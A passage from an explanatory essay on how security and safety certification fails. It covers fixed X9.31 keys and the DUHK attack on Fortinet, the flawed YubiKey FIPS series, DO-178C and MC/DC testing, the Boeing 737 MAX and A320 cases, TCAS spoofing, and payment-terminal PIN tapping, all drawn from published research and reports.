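Cohney and colleagues read the FIPS Security Policies of 288 vendors with certificates for X9.31, looking for fixed keys. Of these vendors, 127 did not mention where the key came from, 149 described something the researchers counted as safe, and 12 documented a fixed key, in 40 product lines. Vocera described its key as "Hard-coded in the module", and Cisco described the key in its Aironet wireless equipment as "statically stored in the code".

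The count of 12 could be too high or too low. BeCrypt replied that the fixed key in its module was only for self-tests, and Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory, where an attacker would have trouble reading it. In the other direction, the researchers counted Juniper's SSG 140 as safe because its policy described a properly random key, although ScreenOS 6.2 did not use the X9.31 generator by default. They could check only one of the 12, Fortinet's FortiOS 4 operating system, against actual code.

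#### Reading Fortinet's VPN traffic

Fortinet had written in its policy that the key was "generated external to the module". The researchers reverse-engineered two versions of the software and found the same key in both. NIST had generated this key and printed it as an example in the instructions for testing the generator, so the policy was technically accurate.

When a FortiOS 4 device sets up a VPN connection, it sends one and a half blocks of raw generator output unencrypted. The attacker records this output and guesses, to the microsecond, when the device produced it. This means searching about 67 million combinations, which a 12-core processor did in under a second. The next two blocks form the device's secret number for the key exchange. To find it, the attacker guesses two more timestamps, about 8,000 combinations, and checks each guess against the public value that the device sent.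 The attacker can then compute the connection's keys from the secret number. On Fortinet's hardware, this second search took 3.88 seconds on average. *The DUHK Attack*, the public summary by Cohney, Heninger and Green, gives a more cautious figure of about four minutes for the whole attack.

The attacker only has to observe traffic, so the victim cannot detect the attack. In an internet-wide scan, Cohney and colleagues recovered the generator's state on 23,517 devices with Fortinet's default web certificate. They recovered the secret for a VPN connection on far fewer devices, seven in each of two overlapping groups, partly because most VPN devices do not respond to unknown addresses. For ethical reasons, they attacked only connections they had started themselves.

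The researchers told Fortinet in October 2016, and it released a corrected version that November. They published the attack on 23 October 2017. The same day, *Attack of the week* (2017), on Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, called the attack "fairly absurd" because the vulnerability behind it was absurd too. NIST had advised against X9.31 since 2011 and removed it from the approved list in January 2016, but the old devices were still running.

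The laboratory's algorithm test could not have revealed the problem, because the test supplies its own key and its result does not depend on the key the device uses once installed. Statistical tests of the output would not have revealed it either, because the output looks random to anyone without the key.

The laboratories had the policies, though, and the researchers found the fixed keys by reading them. The researchers argue that the laboratories should have caught a weakness that manufacturers had documented. When asked, NIST mentioned the laboratories' skill and workload, and their conflict of interest in being paid by vendors. Even so, it is hard to call the certificates false, because the rules did not require an unpredictable key and several manufacturers had openly stated that theirs was fixed.

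### The YubiKey FIPS Series

Yubico began selling a FIPS version of its login keys in June 2018. In *Now available! FIPS 140-2 validated YubiKey series* (2018), it promised that the keys met "the most stringent security requirements of US federal agencies". In March 2019, Yubico discovered that the first random values the keys generated after power-up were partly predictable.

In firmware versions 4.4.2 and 4.4.4 of Yubico's FIPS security keys, the start-up self-tests that FIPS 140-2 requires left predictable data in the buffer that supplied random values to the key's applications. The first operations used up this data, and later values were properly random until someone unplugged the key and plugged it in again. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) lists the effect on each kind of operation.

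| First operation after power-up | Predictable bits |
|---|---|
| Making an ECDSA signature | Up to 80 of the nonce's 256 |
| Generating an elliptic-curve key | Up to 80 of at least 256 |
| Generating an RSA key | Up to 80 of at least 2,048 |
| Elliptic-curve encryption | 16 of the private key's 256 or 384 |
| Creating a challenge for smart-card administration | Up to all 64 |

The RSA keys remained safe in practice, since Coppersmith's algorithm needs about half the bits of a prime. ECDSA signatures were in real danger because, by the same arithmetic as in Minerva, four signatures are enough in principle to determine a 256-bit key if each reveals 80 bits of its nonce. People often plug in a login key just before they use it to sign in, so they would commonly send the weak signature. To impersonate someone on a website, an attacker would still have needed the person's password and several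 such signatures, read from encrypted traffic or from the person's computer. Yubico knew of no such attack.

The ordinary YubiKeys did not have the flaw. Customers who bought the validated model got weaker signatures than those who bought the ordinary one, because of tests included to satisfy the validation standard.

#### Why the tests passed

The module had to pass the tests listed in Yubico's *YubiKey 4 Cryptographic Module FIPS 140-2 Cryptographic Module Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2019), which include known-answer tests for the generator and the other algorithms, and a continuous test of the noise source. The generator produced correct output and the noise source worked. The fault was in a buffer between the generator and the applications, and none of the listed tests checked what the applications received.

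In the same policy, Yubico claimed that the module makes its keys from "unmodified DRBG output", meaning numbers straight from the approved generator. The entry is marked "vendor affirmed", so it rested on Yubico's word rather than an algorithm certificate. The claim was false for keys generated right after power-up. Because the flaw was in the certified version and inside the boundary, it contradicts the certificate under the keypad-lock rule.

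NIST has revoked *Certificate #3204* (2018), citing a security flaw in the firmware. It was much less strict with OpenSSL's module 3.1.2, which kept an active certificate while its list of known flaws grew.

#### The replacement

Owners could not update the firmware, so Yubico replaced the keys. Version 4.4.5, which it shipped from 30 April 2019, fixed the flaw. By 13 June, Yubico estimated that most of the affected keys had been replaced or soon would be. It wrote in that day's advisory that 4.4.5 was still undergoing certification under "Scenario 3", one of the program's routes for a modified module. NIST issued *Certificate #3517* (2019) on 3 September, after an examination by UL Verification Services, which had also examined the flawed versions.

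ADMIN's *Yubico Recalls FIPS Yubikeys* reported that firmware version 4.4.5 received certification on 30 April. NIST updated the old certificate that day, and a policy dated 25 March already listed 4.4.5 alongside the two flawed versions. NIST may therefore have added the new firmware to the old certificate first and required a separate validation later.

Yubico (2019) listed the same self-tests in the policy for the replacement module as in the policy for the flawed one. The company had corrected the code, but those tests would not have detected the same mistake if it had recurred.

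### What the later entropy rules add

Entropy measures how hard a value is to guess. For noise sources, NIST uses min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely value. If that value has probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. Yubico rated its noise source at 7.54 bits of min-entropy per 8 bits of output, which means that the most likely of the 256 possible values came up about once in 187 times instead of once in 256. At that rate, a 256-bit key has about 241 bits of strength.

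SP 800-90B, which NIST published in 2018, sets out how to estimate the entropy of a noise source. The laboratory runs statistical tests on raw samples from the source, and the maker must explain why the source is unpredictable. The device must also keep checking the source during operation, in case the source gets stuck or becomes badly biased. FIPS 140-3 requires this kind of assessment for a module that relies on its own noise source.

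These rules are well suited to detecting a failure that Cohney and colleagues mention. Other researchers had factored 184 RSA keys from a sample of about two million generated by Taiwanese identity cards. They suspected that some cards had faulty noise sources, whose raw output had gone into the keys without further processing. Sampling the source might have revealed the fault if the laboratory had tested one of the bad cards.

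The entropy rules would have made no difference for Dual EC, because someone with *d* can compute the next state from the output even if the starting state is perfectly random. FIPS 140-3 modules also run health tests on the generator itself. D.I. Management Services' *CryptoSys PKI Pro Manual* (2025) describes the purpose of these tests as assurance that the generator "continues to operate as designed and implemented". A Dual EC generator with a back door would also be operating as designed and implemented. Customers are safe from it today because NIST removed it from the list after years of public warnings and a newspaper story.

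A new X9.31 module would fail for a similar reason, since the generator is no longer approved. An entropy assessment alone might have missed the fixed key, because Fortinet's noise source could have been excellent even if *K* was public. The approved replacements change their key as they run, so a fixed key would now violate the design. But Cohney and colleagues warn that a careless or malicious programmer could leave out the key update in CTR_DRBG, one of those replacements. The output would still look random to anyone without the key, so someone would have to find the omission in the code.

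The YubiKey flaw would probably have passed too. Yubico had already estimated the entropy of its noise source, and the estimate may well have been right. SP 800-90B includes a test for data that is the same after every power-up, in which the laboratory restarts the device many times and compares the first samples. But the laboratory takes those samples from the noise source, and it would have found the 80 predictable bits only by sampling the buffer that the applications used.

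## Flight software under DO-178C

None of the tests behind the YubiKey's certificate traced a random number from the generator to the program that used it. DO-178C calls for that kind of tracing throughout aircraft software. Aircraft makers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise the code, and they keep a written record that regulators can inspect.

RTCA published the first DO-178 in 1982. The current version, DO-178C, appeared about thirty years later and changed fairly little from DO-178B, the 1992 edition. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft and engines, not software alone. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) that this is because many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems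 that engineers had thought were separate.

### Levels, tracing and independence

Before anyone writes the software, a separate safety assessment identifies the worst effect a failure could have. That effect sets the design assurance level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The counts below come from slides by Rushby (2017).

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence | What the tests must reach in the code |
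|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 33 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous, with a crew that may not cope | 69 | 21 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No rule |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No rule |

A typical objective is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. At level D the developers mainly show that the software's general requirements fit those of the aircraft system, and that the finished program meets them. At level C they must also write detailed requirements and check the code against them. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but level A requires independence for twelve more objectives than level B. Ansys, which sells development tools, explains independence as verification by someone who did not produce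 the item. That person can work for the same company.

Developers trace in both directions, looking for requirements that no code implements and for code that doesn't trace to any requirement. This would probably have exposed the keypad lock's star-and-hash opening. It wasn't in the requirements, so no test written from them would have run the code for it, and the developers would have had to explain why that code was there.

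EASA, the European regulator, accepts DO-178C through *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, which describes the guidance as objectives, activities that satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence. This evidence is about how people developed and checked the software. Meeting all 71 objectives does not show that the software fails less often than any particular rate, and DO-178C contains no guarantee of such a rate.

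In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. They concluded that correct software is safe only if its requirements already contain everything needed for safety, and the requirements for the aircraft's systems are written outside DO-178C. Developers who follow the standard may therefore implement bad requirements correctly. They also had trouble finding out why particular objectives were included. The committee that wrote DO-178C had broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were needed, but not on the reasons, and even less on which objectives belong at which level.

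### Four tests out of eight

The coverage rule for level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies to decisions in the code. One such decision is whether to raise the ground spoilers, the wing panels that rise after touchdown and press the aircraft onto its wheels. A simplified requirement could be to raise them if the pilot has armed them (*A*) and either both main landing-gear legs carry weight (*B*) or the wheels are spinning fast (*C*). The decision is then "*A* and (*B* or *C*)".

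A decision with three conditions has eight possible combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough to satisfy modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it.

| Test | *A*: armed | *B*: weight on both legs | *C*: wheels spinning | Raise spoilers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
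| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in *A*, tests 1 and 3 only in *B*, and tests 3 and 4 only in *C*. According to LDRA, a maker of testing tools, a decision with *n* conditions needs tests for at least *n* + 1 of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations. For ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024. Examiners without a coverage tool can check a developer's claim by hand, using the five steps in Hayhurst's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

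Suppose an aircraft lands in a crosswind on a wet runway. One leg touches first, and the wheels skate over the water without spinning up. The pilot needs the spoilers, but the spoilers stay down because *B* and *C* are both false. This is test 3, and the software passes it because the expected answer in the last column comes from the requirement. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 with similar logic landed at Warsaw in roughly these conditions. The second leg took about nine seconds to touch down firmly, and the spoilers and reverse thrust came late. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

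The four tests can also miss a programming error. If the programmer writes "exactly one of *B* and *C*" instead of "at least one", all four results stay the same and the tests still meet the coverage rule. The spoilers would fail to rise only when both conditions were true, as in an ordinary landing on a dry runway. Developers would almost certainly catch this mistake, since they also have to test normal operation, but in a less familiar function they might not think to test the missing combination.

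Rushby finds two uses for MC/DC besides thorough testing. Developers must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. Measuring coverage also exposes code that no requirements-based test can reach. A developer who replaced MC/DC with another method of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing, because DO-178B does not state the purpose of MC/DC.

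### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA requires catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Rushby reconstructs the figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about ten million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten possible catastrophic failures apiece, it has a hundred possible catastrophic failures. Each must occur at a rate of no more than about 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour if none is to be expected in the life of the fleet.

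Nobody can confirm that rate by testing. If software fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is *e*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 10<sup>−9</sup>, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software with exactly that rate would have had only a 5 percent chance of completing it. This means solving

*e*<sup>−*λt*</sup> = 0.05

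which gives *λt* ≈ 3, so *t* is about three billion hours, or some 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need 342 years. Even 10,000 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a century to accumulate the hours, and the developers could not change the software in the meantime.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take over 1.1 million years to appear when testing one copy, and about 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), considered what a run without failures should lead one to believe about the future. For someone who starts with no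 opinion about the software, *t* hours without a failure give only an even chance of another *t* hours without one.

One possible solution is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. Suppose each of three versions gives a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will be wrong together only about three times in 10<sup>12</sup> runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Showing that the versions of a flight-control program fail independently would again take more testing than anyone can do.

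A developer could also point to the good record of its methods. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all *n* earlier projects succeeded, and one started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance that the next product will fall short. In practice the evidence is weaker, because nobody has confirmed that the earlier products reached the target either.

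The standard's writers had considered failure rates but abandoned them because, as an earlier edition explained, no existing way of estimating the probability of software errors was trustworthy enough for certification. Rushby's slides, *Scientific Certification*, summed up the attitude: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried." Littlewood and Strigini, who quote the earlier edition, accepted its reason but were unhappy with the conclusion, since regulators still needed the very low failure rate and were settling for evidence that could not establish it.

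In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported that people had cited their own argument to defend DO-178B, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate 10<sup>−9</sup>, the standard was right not to require it. They still thought that certifiers should state how confident they are, even when the answer is embarrassing. They also noted that fast computers now allow enormous numbers of simulated tests. The doubt is then whether the test oracle is correct. The oracle is the program or person that decides whether each answer is right, as a scorer does for an AI system. If it has the same misconception as the software, it will accept wrong answers, and even a billion tests will provide little evidence that the software is correct.

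### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia and killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading that the nose was dangerously high.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. It read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from one of the aircraft's two sensors. It could act again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the crew countered MCAS more than twenty times before they lost control.

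In its final report of October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported no programming error in MCAS and traced the design to Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing had expected crews to recognise an unwanted activation within seconds and counter it, and had rated the effect of such an activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had therefore considered a single sensor acceptable. The US National Transportation Safety Board added that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted activation in a simulator, but had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause one. In flight, a false reading also set off several other warnings, which competed for the crew's attention.

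MCAS met its requirements, so an examiner who checked the code against them could have made no mistakes and still passed it. The accidents therefore don't contradict the claim that a developer makes under DO-178C, but they do contradict the FAA's approval of the aircraft, because FAA rules don't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe and here one faulty sensor was enough to start the chain of events.

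Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022 and also blamed repeated commands from MCAS. They attributed the false sensor reading to an electrical fault that dated from the aircraft's production. The NTSB disagreed, concluding that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. It also criticized the report for saying too little about the crew's actions. In both accounts MCAS acted on one bad sensor, so the disagreement doesn't change the finding about MCAS.

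#### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The FAA lets approved staff at a manufacturer make certification findings on its behalf, although the manufacturer pays them. According to the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing by November 2016. Delegation is partly a practical necessity, because the FAA has far fewer engineers than the industry it regulates, and a company's engineers know their own systems best.

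The arrangement failed in this case because some FAA officials did not learn that MCAS had become more powerful. Boeing originally designed it to move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, the company raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speed. The Inspector General found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators convened by the FAA, concluded in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees who acted for the FAA.

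The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the requirements for MCAS. The system now compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once for each real event and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

#### An alert that did not meet its requirement

Another program on the MAX did violate its requirements. Boeing had specified that every aircraft would alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In the software that its supplier delivered, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so about four-fifths of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing discovered this in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update.

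This flaw contradicts what the developers had to show under DO-178C, because the program did not meet a clear requirement. Reviews and tests are meant to catch such a mismatch. Most likely, the supplier's detailed requirements had already tied the alert to the display, so every later check would have compared the code with requirements that contained the same mistake.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft recovered, but the crew diverted to Tampa, where at least fifteen people went to hospital. Airbus examined the event and announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service, needed a change before they could carry passengers again.

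The fault was in the elevator aileron computer, which turns commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the tail and wing surfaces. The aircraft's computer was running software version L104. Europe's regulator issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to replace it before the next flight with a computer running the earlier version, L103+. The regulator warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could overload the aircraft's structure. Technicians could reload the earlier software in a few hours on most aircraft, but several hundred older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than a hundred aircraft left to modify.

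Airbus stated the cause with more confidence than the regulator, which described a computer malfunction in its directive only as a "possible contributing factor". Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, doubted that the sun was responsible, since solar activity had been unremarkable that day. He suggested a cosmic ray from further away. Particles from either source can flip a bit in a computer's memory.

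A flipped bit is a hardware event, and testing a program against its requirements does not normally reveal how it behaves when its memory is corrupted. Aircraft designers protect against this with duplicate computers, error-correcting memory and checks that reject implausible values. If Airbus had required L104 to tolerate a corrupted value and it did not, the software broke its requirements. If that requirement was missing or too weak, this is another case like MCAS. The directive did not explain how the two versions differed, so it does not show which of these happened.

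The regulator's response was much faster than any in the security schemes. NIST left OpenSSL's validated module active while its list of flaws grew, whereas European officials barred a certified version from flight within a day of Airbus's announcement. They could do so because an older certified version that had been in service for years was ready to load. That option seldom exists in security, where an older version usually has more publicly known vulnerabilities than the new one.

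### Software under attack

DO-178C addresses accidents, and the reasoning behind a safety assessment does not hold when someone causes the failure deliberately. Suppose each of two sensors gives a false reading in one hour out of 100,000. If they fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, which comfortably meets the target. An attacker who can send false signals to both sensors can make them fail together at any time. Similarly, a programming error that appears for one input in a trillion may never matter in ordinary flight, but an attacker who has found that input can send it every time.

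RTCA and its European counterpart therefore wrote separate standards to address what they call intentional unauthorized electronic interaction. DO-326A, from 2014, sets out a process in which the manufacturer lists the parts of the aircraft worth attacking and the connections through which an attacker could reach them, such as maintenance laptops and passenger internet. The manufacturer rates the possible effects on the scale used for accidental failures, then shows that its protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. DO-356A, revised in 2018, supplies the methods, including "refutation", in which testers try to disprove the security claims, for example by attacking the system or feeding it malformed data.

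Refutation makes aviation certification more like the vulnerability analysis in the Common Criteria, but both cover only the attacks that the testers think of. DO-326A does require the manufacturer to examine the whole aircraft, including connections that a Common Criteria vendor could treat as part of a trusted environment.

Europe has required a security assessment for new large aircraft since 2021. The FAA has long imposed security conditions on individual aircraft types and proposed a general rule in August 2024. These requirements mostly apply to new designs and significant changes, but airlines keep aircraft for decades.

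#### False aircraft on a collision-avoidance display

On 21 January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on TCAS II, the system that warns airliner pilots of a possible collision. The system on each aircraft sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, calculates their distance from the reply times, and displays instructions to climb or descend if one comes too close. Neither the queries nor the replies carry proof of who sent them.

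Researchers from the University of Genoa and the Swiss defence procurement agency, among others, built a transmitter that answers quickly enough to pass for a nearby aircraft. An attacker can use it to put false aircraft on the cockpit display and possibly trigger an instruction to climb or descend. CISA listed no fix for this flaw, CVE-2024-9310. The other flaw, CVE-2024-11166, lets an attacker pose as a ground station and turn the collision-avoidance system's sensitivity down so far that it stops giving instructions. A newer transponder or collision-avoidance system prevents that attack. CISA considered both attacks unlikely outside a laboratory because they need very specific conditions.

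Better testing of certified TCAS units against their specification would not have removed the flaws. As with Dual EC, the flaws are in the approved design, which the equipment implements correctly. The designers of TCAS were concerned with faulty transponders and crowded skies. A DO-326A assessment would require somebody to ask who else could transmit on those frequencies, but a single manufacturer could not add authentication unless the equipment on everyone else's aircraft changed too.

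### What the safety record supports

Defenders of aviation certification have better evidence than anyone in computer security. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX accidents. Between 1968 and 1977, one died for every 350,000. Aircraft came to depend on software over the same decades. Before the MAX accidents, Rushby wrote that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to a software error. Software had also prevented crashes. Improved ground-proximity warnings largely ended accidents in which disoriented crews flew a sound aircraft into the ground, which had caused half of all aviation deaths.

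DO-178C and its predecessors deserve some credit for this record. Rushby found, from incident reports and what practitioners told him, that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. The MAX's missing alert may be an exception, depending on where the supplier went wrong. Even so, producing large programs that nearly always do what their requirements state is a considerable achievement, and it is what the objectives require.

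The contribution of the individual objectives is much less clear. Andy German, who worked on static analysis of certified avionics code, reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. If that holds generally, the expensive extra steps at level A, including MC/DC, may add little. Researchers cannot compare software developed with and without the standard in airline service, because no airline flies a comparable fleet whose software was developed without it.

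Rushby lists other possible reasons for the record. Only a few companies write such software, and most have long experience. Designs change slowly, aircraft makers watch their suppliers closely, and investigators study every serious incident and publish what they learn. Pilots and backup systems also catch many failures before they become accidents. He worried that some of these protections were weakening as manufacturers outsourced work to firms without the same safety culture.

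He also offers a way to connect evidence of correctness with a failure rate, building on work by Littlewood and others. It treats the software as possibly perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure:

chance of failure ≤ (chance that the software is imperfect) × (chance that it fails if imperfect)

Aviation regulators in effect set the last term to 1, so the development process alone has to deliver the 10<sup>−9</sup>. Rushby doubts that it does. He guesses from recorded incidents that recent software fails at a rate of around 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour or worse. He also thinks aircraft makers' extensive testing of the complete system could plausibly keep the last term below 10<sup>−3</sup>. Level A development would then need to account for only about 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one imperfect program in ten thousand. Rushby offers these rough numbers as a sketch, but on this estimate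 the process provides much less assurance than the official target implies.

The aviation industry can at least correct its estimates, because a failure in flight is hard to miss. Aircraft carry recorders, from which investigators can usually reconstruct what the software received and did. A smart card, however, still works after someone extracts its key, so the issuer may never learn of the attack and count it.

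## Payment terminals and who pays the examiner

When criminals copy a bank card, the owner usually notices because money disappears from the account. British banks often responded to complaints by arguing that the thief had used the right PIN, so the customer must have been careless or dishonest. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) reports that banks asked courts to accept the certification of their equipment as evidence for this, and frequently did not disclose the certification reports.

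In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two of the most widely used payment terminals in the country, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for under $20 each. Both models had passed a security evaluation, but an attacker with simple tools could collect card details and PINs from either.

### A paperclip and a needle

In the British system, the customer types a PIN into the terminal, which passes it to the card's chip for checking. British banks had chosen cheap cards that could not decrypt a PIN, so the terminal sent it unencrypted. The chip also sent the terminal a copy of the data on the card's magnetic strip. Anyone who tapped the connection between the terminal and the chip could make a fake magnetic-strip card and use it to withdraw cash abroad or at some British cash machines. The cheaper cards saved the banks perhaps a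 dollar on each of 70 million accounts.

Ingenico's terminal had a switch that tripped when someone opened the case, a layer of fine wiring to detect drilling, and a processor embedded in resin. These protected the banks' secret keys fairly well. But anyone could open the compartment for optional cards in the back. A bent paperclip pushed through a hole inside it reached the line that carried the PIN, and the compartment had room to hide a recorder. The researchers tapped the Dione by drilling a 0.8 mm hole in the back and pushing in a 4 cm needle. With practice, attaching either tap took minutes. They also tapped a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme, with the owner's consent, and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN.

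The core specifications for chip cards ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa. An industry insider who had helped design a closely related product told the researchers that each of its modules met or exceeded best practice, but that the designers had no guidance on how their module fitted into the whole. An examiner who checked one module at a time could therefore have passed all of them.

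### What the approvals covered

Visa had approved both terminals. To be approved, a terminal had to meet one of four conditions: defeating its tamper detection cost over $25,000 per terminal, or planting a PIN-stealing bug was detectable, took more than ten hours, or cost over $25,000. Drimer and colleagues concluded that neither terminal met any of them. Their conclusion about the ten-hour condition is debatable, because working out where to put the paperclip presumably took much longer than inserting it.

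APACS, the British banks' trade association, had also approved the Ingenico terminal, under a Protection Profile that APACS had written. The profile required the terminal to resist the addition of "any PIN tapping device", by detecting it with high probability or by responding automatically, but the terminal did neither. The paperclip attack contradicts this approval under the rule from the keypad lock, because the profile named the attack that succeeded.

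The terminal never had a Common Criteria certificate, so the paperclip attack does not contradict one. APACS called the terminal "Common Criteria Evaluated". A laboratory licensed for Common Criteria work had examined it, but no national authority had reviewed the examination or issued a certificate. Few people would notice the difference between "evaluated" and "certified", and one of the researchers had seen the banks' expert witnesses rely in court on a terminal being "certified".

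Drimer and colleagues doubted that any cheap, compact terminal could meet the APACS requirement. They described a thin flexible circuit, which they had not built, that a thief could slide into the card slot. It would sit between the card and the reader's contacts and bypass every tamper sensor. If they were right, a strict laboratory would have had to fail every such terminal, and the banks could not have run their card system without terminals.

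### How the industry answered

In November 2007 Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson sent a draft of their findings to Visa, APACS, both manufacturers and GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the Common Criteria scheme in Britain. Visa never acknowledged it, although somebody there downloaded the paper. Ingenico did not answer their questions. Verifone, which by then owned the Dione product line, pointed to the other organisations. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* adds that both Verifone and APACS refused to name the laboratories or show the reports.

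APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the terminals in service. It argued that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler methods, and that few terminals had been compromised. The researchers knew of two criminal cases in which prosecutors accused the defendants of stealing eight-figure sums. APACS also claimed to know of no credible evaluation scheme that publishes its reports, although Common Criteria authorities publish a summary report on every product they certify.

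GCHQ replied that this duty to publish applied only to certified products. It would object if a company falsely called a product certified, but not if the company called it evaluated. Nobody could discipline the laboratory either. Only the authority that had licensed it could withdraw the licence, and APACS would not reveal which country that authority was in.

### The economics of evaluation

In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria explain certification with George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. A town has 100 cars for sale, half of them worth $2,000 and half worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but at that price the owners of good cars won't sell. Mostly bad cars remain, and the price falls towards $1,000. Buyers of security products have the same problem, and a certificate should let them identify the good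 ones.

Buyers who rely on a certificate have to trust the laboratory that evaluated the product. Under the Orange Book, government engineers examined products, often for two or three years. European schemes let vendors hire commercial laboratories for all but the highest grades, and the Common Criteria adopted that model. According to *SoK*, an evaluation routinely takes months to years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A vendor therefore has good reason to pick a laboratory that charges less, asks fewer questions and finishes sooner. Buyers see the same certificate whichever laboratory did the work, so a strict laboratory can lose business and gains little in return.

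Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. This is only weak evidence that laboratories under the same scheme differ in strictness, because a laboratory that lost a contract for other reasons might also blame its high standards. A better test would be to give the same flawed product to several laboratories and compare their verdicts.

Vendors can also influence what the laboratory tests for. Anderson and Fuloria describe American standards for high-security locks that specified how long a lock should resist picking but left out bumping, which opens many of the same locks with a cut-down key and a soft hammer. They attribute the omission to vendors, who in effect wrote the standards around threats they could handle.

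In the payment system, the people who suffered from a bad evaluation had no part in it. Shops chose terminals from a list that the banks had approved, and many banks offered only one make. If a thief copied a card and the bank rejected the complaint, the cardholder lost the money. Someone who can prevent a loss but doesn't bear it will take too little care, which economists call moral hazard.

A weak certificate may attract the worst vendors. In 2006 Ben Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be malicious as randomly chosen sites. If a certificate costs less than fixing the product, a careless vendor has more to gain from buying one than a careful vendor does.

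Anderson and Fuloria were more hopeful about industrial control systems, because factory and power-station owners buy the equipment themselves and are liable if sabotage causes damage. They advised the industry not to adopt the Common Criteria. ABB, which makes such equipment and would have had to pay for evaluations, funded Fuloria's research, but readers can judge the two researchers' argument about liability on its merits.

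### Licences, reviews and repeat inspections

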